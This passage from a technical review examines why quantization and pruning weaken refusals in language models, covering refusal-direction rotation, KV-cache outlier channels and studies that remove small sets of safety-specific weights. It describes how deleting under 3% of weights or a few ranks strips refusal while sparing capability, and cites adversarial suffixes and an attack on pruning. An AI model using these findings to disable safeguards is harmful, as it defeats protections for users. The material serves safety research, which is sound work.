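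Rounding to 4 bits can measurably rotate the refusal direction. Varshney simulated quantization of Qwen2.5-1.5B and computed the direction at each precision from 89 prompts of each kind. The cosine with the original direction was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647 at 4 bits, an angle of about 15 degrees. Directions computed from two halves of the prompts, both run through the 4-bit model, were closer to each other, with a cosine of 0.9803 and a standard deviation of 0.0052. Activations along the original direction also shrank by about 7% on average.

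The study does not show whether this rotation makes the model refuse less often. Varshney collected 45,000 replies but withheld the refusal rates because they came from a keyword search that no one had checked against human judgment.

### Four probes of the dangerous builds

Kadadekar applied four probes to the internals of 17 combinations of model and format (six originals, five AWQ builds and six GPTQ builds), including builds that had lost refusals. The detailed results are in Banterhearts' *Mechanistic Safety Probing Under Quantization* (2026). The table lists the seven AWQ and GPTQ builds that Kadadekar classed as hidden-danger, with their refusal rates from the keyword search.

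| Build | Cosine with the original direction | Length relative to the original | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | 0.985 | 1.006 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | 0.980 | 0.985 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | 0.991 | 0.994 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.982 | 0.994 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | 0.999 | 1.002 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | 0.998 | 1.006 | −12.3 |
| phi-2, GPTQ | 0.995 | 0.977 | −55.5 |

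The cosine between the refusal directions before and after rounding was at least 0.98 in every case, and the direction's length changed by at most 2.3%. The amount of rotation poorly predicts how many refusals a model loses. The direction rotated more in the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-3B than in the phi-2 build, but the Llama build lost less than half as many refusals.

Kadadekar also reports that the cosine did not separate hidden-danger builds from the others (p = 0.606). This is a weak test, because the other four builds lost refusals too. Banterhearts gives the group sizes as eight and two, but its group averages match a comparison of the seven builds above with the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, would have been labelled hidden-danger if its text quality had not also fallen.

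The difference in software between Kadadekar's baselines and the AWQ and GPTQ builds may also matter here. For the probes, however, the original models ran in the same library as the AWQ builds. If the software caused part of the apparent loss of refusals, the probes would show little change inside the models, as they did.

The first-token entropy probe measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible first words. AWQ raised the entropy in four of five builds and GPTQ lowered it in five of six. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell by over 60 points under both methods, although its entropy rose by 0.073 under AWQ and fell by 0.394 under GPTQ. Entropy can be equally low whether a model strongly favours "I cannot" or "Sure, here", so this null result does not show that the gap between refusing and complying stayed the same. The confidence probe also found nothing, but it is nearly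 the same measurement, since its changes across the 11 builds had a correlation of −0.99 with the changes in entropy.

For the remaining probe, Kadadekar took each original model and picked the 5% of activation dimensions whose averages differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, calling them safety-associated neurons. Quantization changed their values 1.39 times as much as those of the other dimensions, and the ratio was above 1 in all 11 builds.

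However, that figure may reflect the size of the activations and have nothing to do with safety. A dimension with large activations is more likely to differ greatly between two sets of prompts, and its absolute error is also likely to be larger. Suppose rounding changes every dimension by 2% of its typical value. If the selected dimensions are 1.4 times as large as the rest, their error is also 1.4 times as large, even though rounding treats all dimensions alike. Kadadekar could have tested this by dividing each error by the dimension's usual spread, or by comparing the selected dimensions with others of the same size, but did neither.

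The ratio also doesn't predict which builds are dangerous (p = 0.979). It was 1.19 for phi-2, which by keyword count lost most of its refusals, but 1.55 for the AWQ build of Qwen2.5-7B, which Kadadekar did not class as hidden-danger.

Banterhearts suggests that a model with a short refusal direction can tolerate less rounding error. The direction's length was 4.7 in Llama-3.2-1B and about 60 in Qwen2.5-7B, and hidden-danger builds tended to have shorter directions (p = 0.036). But activation sizes differ between models, so raw lengths aren't comparable. Phi-2 had the longest direction, 72.3, and still lost refusals.

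### How a refusal can fail at a cosine of 0.97

Refusals can change considerably even when the refusal direction barely does, because the direction is a difference between average activations, while whether the model refuses a prompt depends on that prompt's own activation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one along the original refusal direction and one perpendicular to it. The model refuses when the first coordinate is above 6.

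| Prompt | Original activation | Quantized activation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmless prompt | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | helps, then helps |
| Average harmful prompt | (10, 0) | (9, 2) | refuses, then refuses |
| Weakly refused harmful prompt | (6.5, 0) | (5.5, 2) | refuses, then complies |

The original refusal direction is (10, 0) − (2, 0) = (8, 0), and the quantized one is (9, 2) − (1, 0) = (8, 2). The cosine between them is 8 / √68, or 0.97, and the quantized direction is 3% longer. The model now answers the weakly refused prompt, even though refusal looks intact by both measures.

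The model fails to refuse the prompt because quantization lowered the first coordinate by 1 for every prompt, not because the direction rotated. That shift cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, so it doesn't change the direction. If the second coordinate had stayed at 0, the cosine would be exactly 1 and the model would still fail to refuse. With a lost response, where the activations stayed the same but the threshold rose from 6 to 7, the model would also answer the prompt and the cosine would again be 1.

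A rotation of this size does little damage by itself. Turning an activation of length 6.5 until its cosine with the old direction is 0.97 lowers its first coordinate to 6.3, which is still enough for a refusal. A refusal would fail only if its first coordinate was already within about 3% of the threshold.

Measures that compare rankings have the same weakness. Varshney shifted a set of artificial scores by a constant. This kept their order, so the probability that a random positive case scored above a random negative one did not change, but accuracy at a fixed threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%.

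### Does a compressed model still recognize danger?

A model might comply with a harmful request because it no longer recognizes the harm, or because it recognizes the harm and helps anyway. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models recognized harm at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The researchers used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an internal activation makes the model more likely to produce later. They applied it at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, and counted how many of the top 100 words in each layer came from a list about danger, illegality and refusal.

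Their recognition score is the probability that a random dangerous prompt brings up more of these words than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. They used 313 dangerous prompts and 320 harmless prompts with alarming wording, so a model couldn't score well just by reacting to words like "kill". A compliance score works the same way with words about willingness to help.

Rounding to 8 bits changed the recognition score by at most 0.011 in any model. The table shows the changes from 16 to 4 bits in the four models without extra safety training or deliberate removal of refusals.

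| Model | Recognition score | Compliance score | Harmful replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 0.597 → 0.644 | 20.4% → 18.8% | 38.3% → 40.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 0.497 → 0.545 | 4.8% → 4.8% | 70.6% → 72.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 0.242 → 0.280 | 6.7% → 5.4% | 75.4% → 78.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 0.662 → 0.675 | 2.2% → 2.2% | 95.8% → 96.2% |

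Rounding to 4 bits left recognition almost intact in three of the four models and weakened it in the smallest. In the Qwen models, compliance words became somewhat more common on dangerous prompts, which Prosvirnin and colleagues regard as the main weakness of quantized models. Their behavioural results don't support that, since harmful replies did not increase in any of the four models and refusals rose slightly. The compliance score is also hard to interpret, because polite refusals contain helpful-sounding words too. Gemma, for example, refused nearly every dangerous prompt but had the highest compliance score in the table.

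The experiment shows that 4-bit rounding can leave a model's recognition of harm intact, although the score, like Varshney's ranking measure, would not detect a shift that affected all prompts equally. Since none of these models became less safe, the experiment can't show why others do.

### Rotation, movement and lost response compared

Rotation of the refusal direction is a poor explanation for the safety lost in quantization. The cosines between the directions before and after quantization were at least 0.98 in Kadadekar's builds and 0.96 in Varshney's 4-bit model. Rotations that small could cause large losses only if many refusals were already very close to the threshold. A single cosine can miss damage to other directions, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one safety direction left 30% to 50% of refusals in some categories intact.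 But those were mostly refusals for reasons other than safety, and refusals of harmful requests fell almost to zero.

Movement is a more plausible explanation, but only a partial one. It can turn weak refusals into compliance without changing the cosine. Kaya measured it in the expected direction in two models, but it also occurred in builds whose behaviour did not change. Xu and colleagues found that rounding the KV cache to 3 bits disturbed the refusal direction about eight times as much in Qwen-2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B, so the size of the effect can vary widely between models.

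Quantization also changes the later layers, which turn the refusal signal into words. If those layers respond less to the signal, that could explain why similar movement of the refusal direction has different effects. The existing tests can't confirm this. Chhabra and Khalili added the whole refusal direction to their quantized models, which might be enough to cause a refusal even if the later layers had become half as sensitive. Adding a tenth of the direction, then a fifth, and so on, to both the original and the quantized model would show whether the quantized model needs more of it to refuse.

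There is good evidence that pruning rotates the refusal direction and changes where it is strongest, but neither change predicts how many refusals a model loses. These changes probably contribute to the loss, since boosting the original direction restored some refusals. The later layers of a pruned model still respond to its refusal direction, but Chhabra and Khalili did not measure whether they respond as strongly as before.

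## Do outlier channels drown the signal that carries refusal?

If rounding pushes activations along the refusal direction, the cause may be outlier channels, the few dimensions whose values range far more widely than the rest. An outlier channel forces a coarse rounding step on the channels with narrower ranges that share its scale. Xu and colleagues argue that refusal often depends on these narrower channels, and that this is why quantizing the KV cache can destroy it.

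### One step for channels of different sizes

A channel's range is the difference between its largest and smallest values. A b-bit quantizer divides this range into 2^b − 1 equal steps, or 15 at 4 bits. If the widest channel in a layer has a range of 30 and the others share its scale, each step is 30 / 15 = 2. A channel with values between −0.5 and 0.5 has a range of 1, half a step, so all its values round to 0. Whatever that channel contributed to telling harmful prompts from harmless ones is lost. With its own scale, it would have a step of 1 / 15, or about 0.067, and could keep 16 different values.

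A channel with a range of 27 loses almost no precision by sharing a step size, because the shared step is 2 and its own would be 1.8. The damage to refusal therefore depends on whether refusal relies on narrow channels or on the outliers.

Xu and colleagues express this as a formula. When the step is small compared with a channel's range, rounding errors spread evenly over one step, and their mean square is the step squared divided by 12. With a shared scale, the step is R / (2^b − 1), where R is the largest range. With separate scales, channel c has a step of R(c) / (2^b − 1). Dividing one mean squared error by the other cancels the 12 and the number of bits. The share of the error that separate scales remove, which they call per-channel reduction or PCR, is

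PCR = 1 − (mean of R(c)² over the channels that carry refusal) / R²

If the refusal channels have a range of 1 and the largest range is 30, PCR is 1 − 1/900, or about 0.999. If the refusal channels have a range of 27 instead, PCR is 1 − 729/900, or 0.19.

The small-step assumption fails for the channels this mechanism concerns. When a channel's value rounds to 0, the error equals the original value, so it can't exceed 0.5 in the example, although the formula allows errors up to 1. If the channel's values are spread evenly, the true reduction is 1 − 1/225, or 0.996. The formula therefore overstates the damage from sharing, but its conclusion holds.

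Xu and colleagues also use PCR for the measured proportional fall in lost refusals when each channel gets its own scale. The two versions can differ because a refusal fails only when the error is larger than its margin, so halving the error could recover all the lost refusals or none.

### Why perplexity might miss the damage

A second derivation concerns the gap between safety and capability. Suppose that rounding adds noise with the same variance to each of an activation's d dimensions, and that refusal depends on only k directions. The signal-to-noise ratio along those directions is then

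refusal ratio = α × overall ratio

where α is the average energy (squared size) along a refusal direction divided by the average energy per dimension of the whole activation. If the overall ratio is 1,000 and α is 0.001, the refusal ratio is 1, which means the noise is as strong as the signal. The activation as a whole would still be very accurate, so perplexity would hardly change.

The argument works only if refusal directions carry far less energy than average, so that α, the ratio of their energy to the average, is far below 1. At α = 1 they are as vulnerable as the average direction, and above 1 they are less vulnerable. Xu and colleagues assume this low energy without measuring it. They choose values of α between 0.001 and 0.01 because those would account for the gap they observed, and they base their claim that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to noise on this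 choice.

Varshney's figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B show a large gap between harmful and harmless prompts, which suggests that the refusal direction has plenty of energy and that outlier channels don't drown it. But the figures come from a middle layer's activations, and the signal could be weaker in the cached keys and values.

Xu and colleagues measured how much of the rounding error falls along the refusal direction. The error along this direction was about eight times as large in Qwen-2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B, but Qwen's total error was 4.5 times as large, so only a factor of 1.8 comes from the error's direction. They measured the noise but not the signal, so their results give no value for α. They also took Qwen's refusal direction from its first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the prompt, so that direction may not control refusal.

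### What happened in eleven models

Xu and colleagues quantized the KV caches of eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, giving each token its own scale in the main tests. Their 1,894 prompts included the 520 harmful AdvBench requests, 320 from HarmBench, and 450 from XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound dangerous. Another 541 came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and they wrote the remaining 63 themselves. The WildGuard classifier labelled the replies and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 200.

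The main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. It doesn't count compliance that turns into refusal, so the table also gives overall refusal rates.

| Model and cache precision | Perplexity | AdvBench refusal rate | Original refusals lost | Refusals of safe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 5.22 → 5.37 | 63.1% → 61.9% | 15.2% | 7.2% → 6.8% |
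| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | 5.30 → 6.66 | 91.9% → 74.6% | 20.1% | 2.0% → 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 bits | 6.43 → 30.96 | 93.1% → 96.3% | 1.7% | 7.6% → 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | 6.86 → 62.12 | 93.8% → 47.7% | 51.6% | 17.2% → 58.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 6.52 → 44,985 | 99.0% → 10.0% | 90.3% | 4.8% → 97.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 7.73 → 2,589 | 99.0% → 8.1% | 91.8% | 16.4% → 48.4% |

Mistral-7B is the main example of a silent failure, but the refusal rates imply that it lost 50 refusals and gained about 44, so it complied with only six more of the 520 requests than before. The original model refused fewer than two-thirds of these requests, so many of its decisions were probably close enough for noise to change them in either direction.

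Yi-1.5-9B is better evidence of disproportionate damage. At 3 bits it stopped refusing 96 prompts and started refusing about six others, and it refused safe prompts no more often than before. Its likelihood loss rose by about 0.23 per token, slightly more than in the most heavily compressed 3-bit weight build that Kurt tested. A developer who checked perplexity would notice the change but might not expect the refusal rate to fall by 17 points.

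In Qwen-2.5-7B, capability failed at least as early as refusal. At 6 bits, its perplexity was 1,803, about 277 times the original model's, and its IFEval accuracy had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%. On the small set of harmful requests that Xu and colleagues wrote, it had lost only 27.8% of its refusals at 6 bits, but 83.3% at 5 bits. At 4 bits, it refused nearly all the safe XSTest prompts but few of the harmful AdvBench requests, so it could no longer tell the two apart.

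Llama-3.1-8B kept refusing as its perplexity rose, but some of the replies counted as refusals were probably gibberish. The human annotators' rules counted garbled replies as refusals, and WildGuard seems to have done the same. When Xu and colleagues rounded only the cached keys to 3 bits, Llama lost 18 refusals. When they also rounded the values, it lost 8. On 16 prompts, Llama complied when only the keys were rounded but not when both were. Its replies to those prompts averaged 1,137 characters with only the keys rounded. With both rounded, they averaged 76 characters and were far less coherent.

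At every precision where one of the eleven models lost more than half its AdvBench refusals, its perplexity was at least nine times the original model's. These large losses are therefore breakdowns of the whole model, and the signal-to-noise argument is needed only to explain smaller losses like Yi's.

### Which layers and channels matter

Xu and colleagues rounded one layer's cache at a time to 3 bits, with a single scale for the layer, and kept the other layers at 16 bits. In Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding the first layer alone removed 82.9% of the AdvBench refusals, and rounding the last removed 56.3%. Rounding any other layer removed at most 1.6%. In Mistral-7B, rounding the most sensitive layer removed 22.3%, and rounding any one of 11 of the 32 layers removed more than 10%.

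Giving each token its own scale had opposite effects on Qwen's two sensitive layers. The loss from the last layer fell from 56.3% to zero, probably because a few tokens with extreme values had set the quantization step for all the others. The loss from the first layer rose to 96.9%. That fits outliers that sit in the same channels for every token, since those channels still share a step with channels whose values span a narrow range. Giving each channel its own scale cut the first layer's loss to 21.4%.

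The next test rounded only some of the channels in each model's most sensitive layer. The table gives the share of AdvBench refusals lost.

| Channels rounded to 3 bits | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All, one shared scale | 82.9% | 22.3% |
| All, separate scales | 21.4% | 6.7% |
| Largest 5% | 16.1% | 6.1% |
| The other 95% | 75.1% | 15.2% |
| Smallest half | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Random 5% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
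| Random half | 49.3% | 10.4% |

Most of the damage comes from rounding the channels that aren't outliers, as the mechanism predicts. But rounding the smallest half of Qwen's channels caused no refusals to fail, which is hard for the mechanism to explain. If the test used the coarse step of the whole layer, those channels lost the most precision, so refusal in Qwen would depend mostly on mid-sized channels. If the test computed a new step for each group of channels, rounding the 95% without the outliers should have been fairly harmless, yet it removed three-quarters of the refusals.

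The damage also comes mostly from the keys. Attention compares the current token with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much weight each one gets, then uses those weights to combine their values. At 4 bits, rounding only the keys removed 92.2% of Qwen's refusals, while rounding only the values removed 0.6%. In eight of the nine main models, the keys accounted for at least 76% of the loss. So the model may fail to refuse because it attends to the wrong parts of the prompt, even if the signal that something is harmful remains. This would harm other abilities too, as it did in Qwen.

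### Three kinds of failure

Xu and colleagues sort models into three types, according to how much separate scales help and how many layers are sensitive:

- **Outlier crushes safety:** refusal depends on narrow channels that share a scale with outliers, so separate scales restore it. DeepSeek-7B, with a measured PCR of 87.5%, is an example.
- **Outlier as safety:** refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves, which already set the step, so separate scales barely help.
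- **Multi-layer dilution:** refusal depends on many layers, so repairing one of them leaves most of the damage. Yi-1.5-9B had 33 sensitive layers out of 48.

None of the eleven models had a PCR below 30%, the threshold for the second type, so that type has no clear example. Which side of the other boundaries a model falls on can depend on the prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B's PCR rose from 54.5% on the researchers' own prompts to 74.2% on AdvBench, while Mistral-7B's fell from 76.9% to 64.4%, so the two models switched sides of the 70% line between moderate and high. Gemma-2-9B's PCR of 100% reflects a drop from three lost refusals to none.

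The third type is hard to apply consistently. Xu and colleagues use it to explain why finer scales made Llama-3.1-8B lose 46% more refusals on their own prompts, but only three of Llama's 32 layers were sensitive. Mixtral-8x7B had 19 sensitive layers, and finer scales helped it a lot. Finer scales also helped Llama on 200 AdvBench prompts, reducing its refusal loss from 100% to 21.5%.

In a shorter account of the work, Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to post-training rather than architecture. Comparing finished models can't establish this, because the models differ in both. Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-72B come from the same family and probably had similar post-training, yet one collapsed at 6 bits and the other at 2.

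### What finer scales recover

The strongest causal test of the mechanism is to change the scales while keeping the number of bits fixed. Xu and colleagues compared one scale per token with KIVI, which gives each key channel its own scale and shares scales among 32 value channels. The table gives the mean squared rounding error and the share of AdvBench refusals lost.

| Model and precision | Error, one scale per token | Refusals lost | Error, KIVI | Refusals lost |
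|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 0.59 | 90.3% | 0.78 | 13.8% |
| Mistral-7B, 2 bits | 0.92 | 80.2% | 0.93 | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2 bits | 1.07 | 58.1% | 1.07 | 17.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 2 bits | 0.39 | 98.0% | 0.79 | 46.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 0.82 | 91.8% | 0.68 | 2.9% |

In four of the five rows, KIVI's average error was at least as large, yet the model kept far more of its refusals. This is almost a matched perturbation, and it shows that how the error is distributed across channels matters more than its size.

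Sharing a scale among groups of 64 channels, which requires fewer scales than giving each channel its own, cut Yi-1.5-9B's loss at 3 bits from 19.9% to 5.4%. It barely helped Qwen at 4 bits, leaving a loss of 88.2%, perhaps because one outlier is enough to make the shared scale too coarse for the rest of its group. Keeping Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits reduced the loss to 1.9%. This confirms that the damage happens in those layers, but it doesn't show whether outliers cause it, because 16 bits removes every kind of rounding error there.

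Rotation, another way to deal with outliers, mixes the channels before rounding so that none stands out, then undoes the mixing to recover the original values. It made Qwen's losses at 2 bits worse, which suggests that shared scales aren't the whole problem, because rotation should otherwise help every model.

A test in vLLM, a program that many companies use to serve models, also points to a second cause, which is rounding error in the outliers themselves. Xu and colleagues stored Qwen-2.5-7B's cache in an 8-bit floating-point format called fp8_e5m2, and the model lost 30 of its 99 refusals on 100 AdvBench prompts. With ordinary 8-bit rounding, which uses evenly spaced values, it had lost 0.2% on the full set. The floating-point format spaces its values more closely near zero. Around 1 the allowed values are 0.25 apart, while a value of 30 is rounded to 28 or 32. An outlier therefore doesn't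 make rounding coarser for channels with a narrow range, and the largest errors fall on the outliers. At least some of Qwen's refusals must depend on large values being precise.

These experiments show that shared scales cause much of the damage in the cache. They don't show that refusal degrades more than other abilities, because finer scales should also restore perplexity.

### Does the same thing happen to weights?

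The cached keys and values are activations, but most compressed models have quantized weights. Weight quantization leaves activations at full precision, so an outlier activation can't make the rounding step coarser for other activations. But it can still magnify the rounding errors in the weights that multiply it, because a layer's output changes by E × x, the weight error times the input. If each weight has an error of about 0.04, and an output is a weighted sum of 100 inputs of size 1 and one outlier of size 30, the errors from the 100 ordinary inputs partly cancel and together contribute about 0.04 × √100 = 0.4, while the outlier alone contributes about 0.04 × 30 = 1.2.

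If the outlier has nearly the same value on every prompt, errors in the weights that multiply it add a nearly constant offset, which could turn many refusals into compliance. AWQ reduces the error in these weights, so if this were the main cause, AWQ builds should keep their refusals better than other builds. Some do, but three of Kadadekar's five AWQ builds lost many of their refusals.

Chang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that activations matter for weight quantization. The errors of different quantization methods correlate closely on ordinary web text, so the size of the error depends largely on the text and the original model. The researchers suggest that activation size affects how errors grow and accumulate from layer to layer. They found that the model relies on precise activations in its late layers for texts with large errors, and that the gates in its feed-forward blocks,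 which control how strongly each neuron responds, were crucial for keeping perplexity low.

This is hard to apply to refusal. The correlation was not measured on harmful prompts, and the most sensitive cache layers in Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and Llama were among the first four layers. The methods also agree on which texts suffer, but not on how the model behaves as a result. In Kaya's tests, different methods changed the same model's compliance by different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions.

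The effect of compression also depends on whether the weights can still perform the computation. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B recalls facts after GPTQ quantization, and repeated the main analysis on three other models. At 4 bits they found signal degradation, in which the model still computes the answer in the usual way but with less precision. When it got a fact wrong, the correct answer typically remained among its top five candidates. At 2 bits they found computation collapse, in which the correct answer fell thousands of places in the model's ranking and the model mostly produced common words such as "the".

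Zhou and colleagues copied activations from the original model into the quantized one to test whether its later layers still worked. At 4 bits, restoring the activation at the last word of the subject, such as the name of a country, often recovered the right answer. At 2 bits it had almost no effect, because the layers meant to use it no longer worked properly.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the rounding error with the 50 directions that carry most of the activations' energy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was about 0.8 at 2 bits and 0.3 at 4 bits, and they describe the 4-bit error as similar to random noise. But if they used the same formula as for their other overlaps, two random sets of 50 directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would overlap by only about 0.012. The 4-bit error would then fall on the main directions far more than chance predicts, contrary to the signal-to-noise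 argument's assumption that it spreads evenly over all dimensions.

The distinction also fits the cache results. Qwen at 6 bits and Gemma at 2 bits look like collapse, and Yi at 3 bits looks like degradation. For 4-bit weight builds that still do well on benchmarks, degradation seems more likely. The model would still compute its refusal, but too weakly to outweigh a complying reply. Zhou and colleagues tested only facts, so applying the distinction to refusal is an analogy. Copying the original model's activations, one layer at a time, into a 4-bit build that has lost refusals would show whether its later layers can still produce a refusal and where the signal weakens.

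## Does pruning remove refusal because it depends on small weights?

Magnitude pruning changes only the smallest weights. If a pruned model refuses less often, its refusals must have depended on those weights, individually or together.

In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, an article about running language models on local devices such as phones and vehicles, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that standard pruning methods "indiscriminately excise lower-magnitude safety weights" and leave benchmark accuracy intact. This would mean that the weights behind refusal are smaller than those behind other abilities. But they inferred this from how often pruned models refused, without measuring the size of any safety weight.

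### Refusals lost and refusals gained

They took six chat models with 1 to 8 billion weights and removed the smallest 10% or 20% of the weights in each. They also rounded the same models' weights to 8 and 4 bits. They gave every version the same 100 harmful requests and used a keyword search to decide whether each reply was a refusal. The table adds up the results for the six models, giving 600 decisions per setting. The last column is the difference between the flips and the lost refusals.

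| Change to the models | Flips | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rounding | 43 | 19 | 24 |
| 4-bit rounding (NF4) | 80 | 34 | 46 |
| Smallest 10% of weights removed | 63 | 28 | 35 |
| Smallest 20% of weights removed | 84 | 44 | 40 |

The pruned models gained about as many refusals as they lost, although Li, Huang and colleagues emphasize the losses. If pruning removed the weights that produce refusals, most changes should be from refusing to complying. This pattern looks more like borderline prompts, where any small error can change whether the model refuses. The keyword list used to detect refusals also includes "illegal", "dangerous" and "harmful", so it can count a helpful reply with a warning as a refusal.

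The study identifies Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B as models whose refusals depend heavily on small weights, because each lost seven refusals at 20% sparsity. But Mistral-7B had already lost seven at 10% sparsity, and it lost nine under 4-bit rounding. Qwen2.5-7B is a better example, but it also gained two refusals, and a net loss of five in 100 could easily be chance. The study doesn't compare removing small weights with removing other weights, and it reports no benchmark scores for the pruned models.

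Li, Huang and colleagues support the claim by citing *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira and colleagues, 2026), whose subtitle describes it as an attack on pruning. An attack shows what someone can deliberately build into a model, so it is weak evidence about where ordinary safety training puts refusals.

### Weights that matter for refusal and little else

There is better evidence that removing a few weights can destroy refusal while sparing most other abilities. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for such weights in the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B.

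They scored every weight twice. The safety text paired harmful requests with the model's own refusals, and the utility text paired ordinary instructions with helpful answers. For each text, the score was

score = average of |weight × gradient|

The gradient is how quickly the model's loss on the reply changes as the weight changes. Multiplying the gradient by the weight estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1. This measure, called SNIP, comes from earlier work on pruning.

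Removing the weights with the highest safety scores was uninformative because it broke the whole model. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 58% to about 35%, below the roughly 38% that guessing would score, given that three of the tasks offer two answers and three offer four. Wei and colleagues therefore isolated the weights that ranked near the top for safety but not for utility.

The safety-specific weights that remained made up less than 3% of the total. The table shows how Llama-2-7B behaved without some of them. The original model refused nearly all the plain requests. In the suffix test, an adversarial suffix followed each request. In the sampling test, an attack counted as successful if at least one of the model's five randomly sampled replies was harmful.

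| Weights removed | Attack success, plain requests | With suffix | With repeated sampling | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86% | 6% | 97% | 89% | 58% |
| 2.10% | 70% | 99% | 91% | 53% |
| 2.41% | 92% | 97% | 95% | 51% |

The last model in the table had lost about a third of its measurable ability, falling from about 20 points above chance to about 13, although Wei and colleagues describe the effect on utility as mild. Some of the successful attacks may also be garbled text, since they counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success. The first row is the strongest evidence of a selective effect, because accuracy did not fall at all, but that model still refused plain requests and complied only under attack.

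A repeat of the experiment removed directions in each layer's output, called ranks, instead of single weights. Removing at most six of Llama-2-7B's 4,096 ranks raised attack success on plain requests to 71%, while average accuracy stayed at 58%. By that measure, only a tiny part of the model is used for refusal alone.

Removing the weights with the lowest safety scores instead slightly improved Llama-2-7B's resistance to both kinds of attack. In the 13B model, removing weights with low SNIP scores helped a little against repeated sampling, but removing those with low Wanda scores (weight size times input size) made the model less robust. Removing 10% of the weights at random was much worse than using either score. It pushed the 7B model's average accuracy below 50% and noticeably weakened its safety.

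### Small weights and low-scoring weights

Wei and colleagues found weights that score high on harmful requests and lower on ordinary text. These weights aren't necessarily small, because a large weight can score low on ordinary text if the model hardly uses it for ordinary text.

Suppose a pruning method must remove one of two weights that feed the same output. Weight A is of medium size, but its input is active almost only on harmful requests. Weight B is small, and its input is active on all kinds of text.

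| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Size of its input on ordinary text | 0.1 | 2 |
| Size of its input on harmful requests | 5 | 2 |
| Wanda score on ordinary text | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Wanda score on harmful requests | 1.50 | 0.10 |

Magnitude pruning removes weight B because it is smaller than weight A. Wanda removes A if it is calibrated on ordinary text, although A matters 15 times as much as B on harmful requests. A model that loses A may refuse less often, but this is because Wanda's scores were calculated without harmful requests, not because of A's size.

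The safety-specific weights that Wei and colleagues identified are unlikely to be the smallest ones, because both scores used to find them grow with the size of the weight. If the weights in a row follow a bell curve, the smallest tenth lie within 0.13 standard deviations of zero, and the median size is 0.67 standard deviations. A weight at the edge of the smallest tenth therefore needs a gradient more than five times as large to match the score of a median weight with an ordinary gradient, and a far larger one to rank near the top. Wei and colleagues don't report the sizes, so this is an inference.

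Refusal could still depend on millions of small weights together, even though each contributes little by itself. A score that evaluates weights one at a time would miss this effect, so testing for it requires removing all the small weights at once.

### What magnitude pruning did to Llama-2-7B

Chhabra and Khalili ran such an experiment by zeroing the smallest half of Llama-2-7B's weights. The pruned model complied with many more plain harmful requests, but this is weaker support for the claim than it seems because the requests had no chat markers. The other tests show how much the missing markers matter.

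| Test | Chat markers | Original | Magnitude-pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, one reply | no | 16% | 60% |
| Plain request, five sampled replies | no | 27% | 50% |
| Request with adversarial suffix | yes | 9% | 35% |
| Plain request, five sampled replies | yes | 0.6% | 1% |

With the markers in place and no adversarial suffix, the pruned model still refused almost every request. Pruning had removed the smaller half of its weights, so refusal in normal use can't depend mainly on small weights in this model. Pruning did make refusal much less robust when the markers were missing or an adversarial suffix was present.

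General damage may explain much of that. The magnitude-pruned model averaged 53.6% on five benchmarks where guessing would score about 40%. A model pruned to the same sparsity with Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions, averaged 61.2% and complied with only 17% of the plain requests. Magnitude pruning therefore reduced both refusals and ability more than Wanda did. Without the markers, a damaged model may also ramble, which a keyword search counts as compliance.

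Such damage is unsurprising given the size of the error. If weights follow a bell curve, zeroing the smallest half changes a weight matrix by about 27% of its norm, though the outliers in real weight matrices would make this somewhat lower. By comparison, the 4-bit rounding error in Kaya's models was about 9%. Removing 10% of the weights at random gives an error of about 32%, close to that of magnitude pruning at 50%, and it also weakened both ability and safety in the experiment by Wei and colleagues.

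### The same sparsity with different weights

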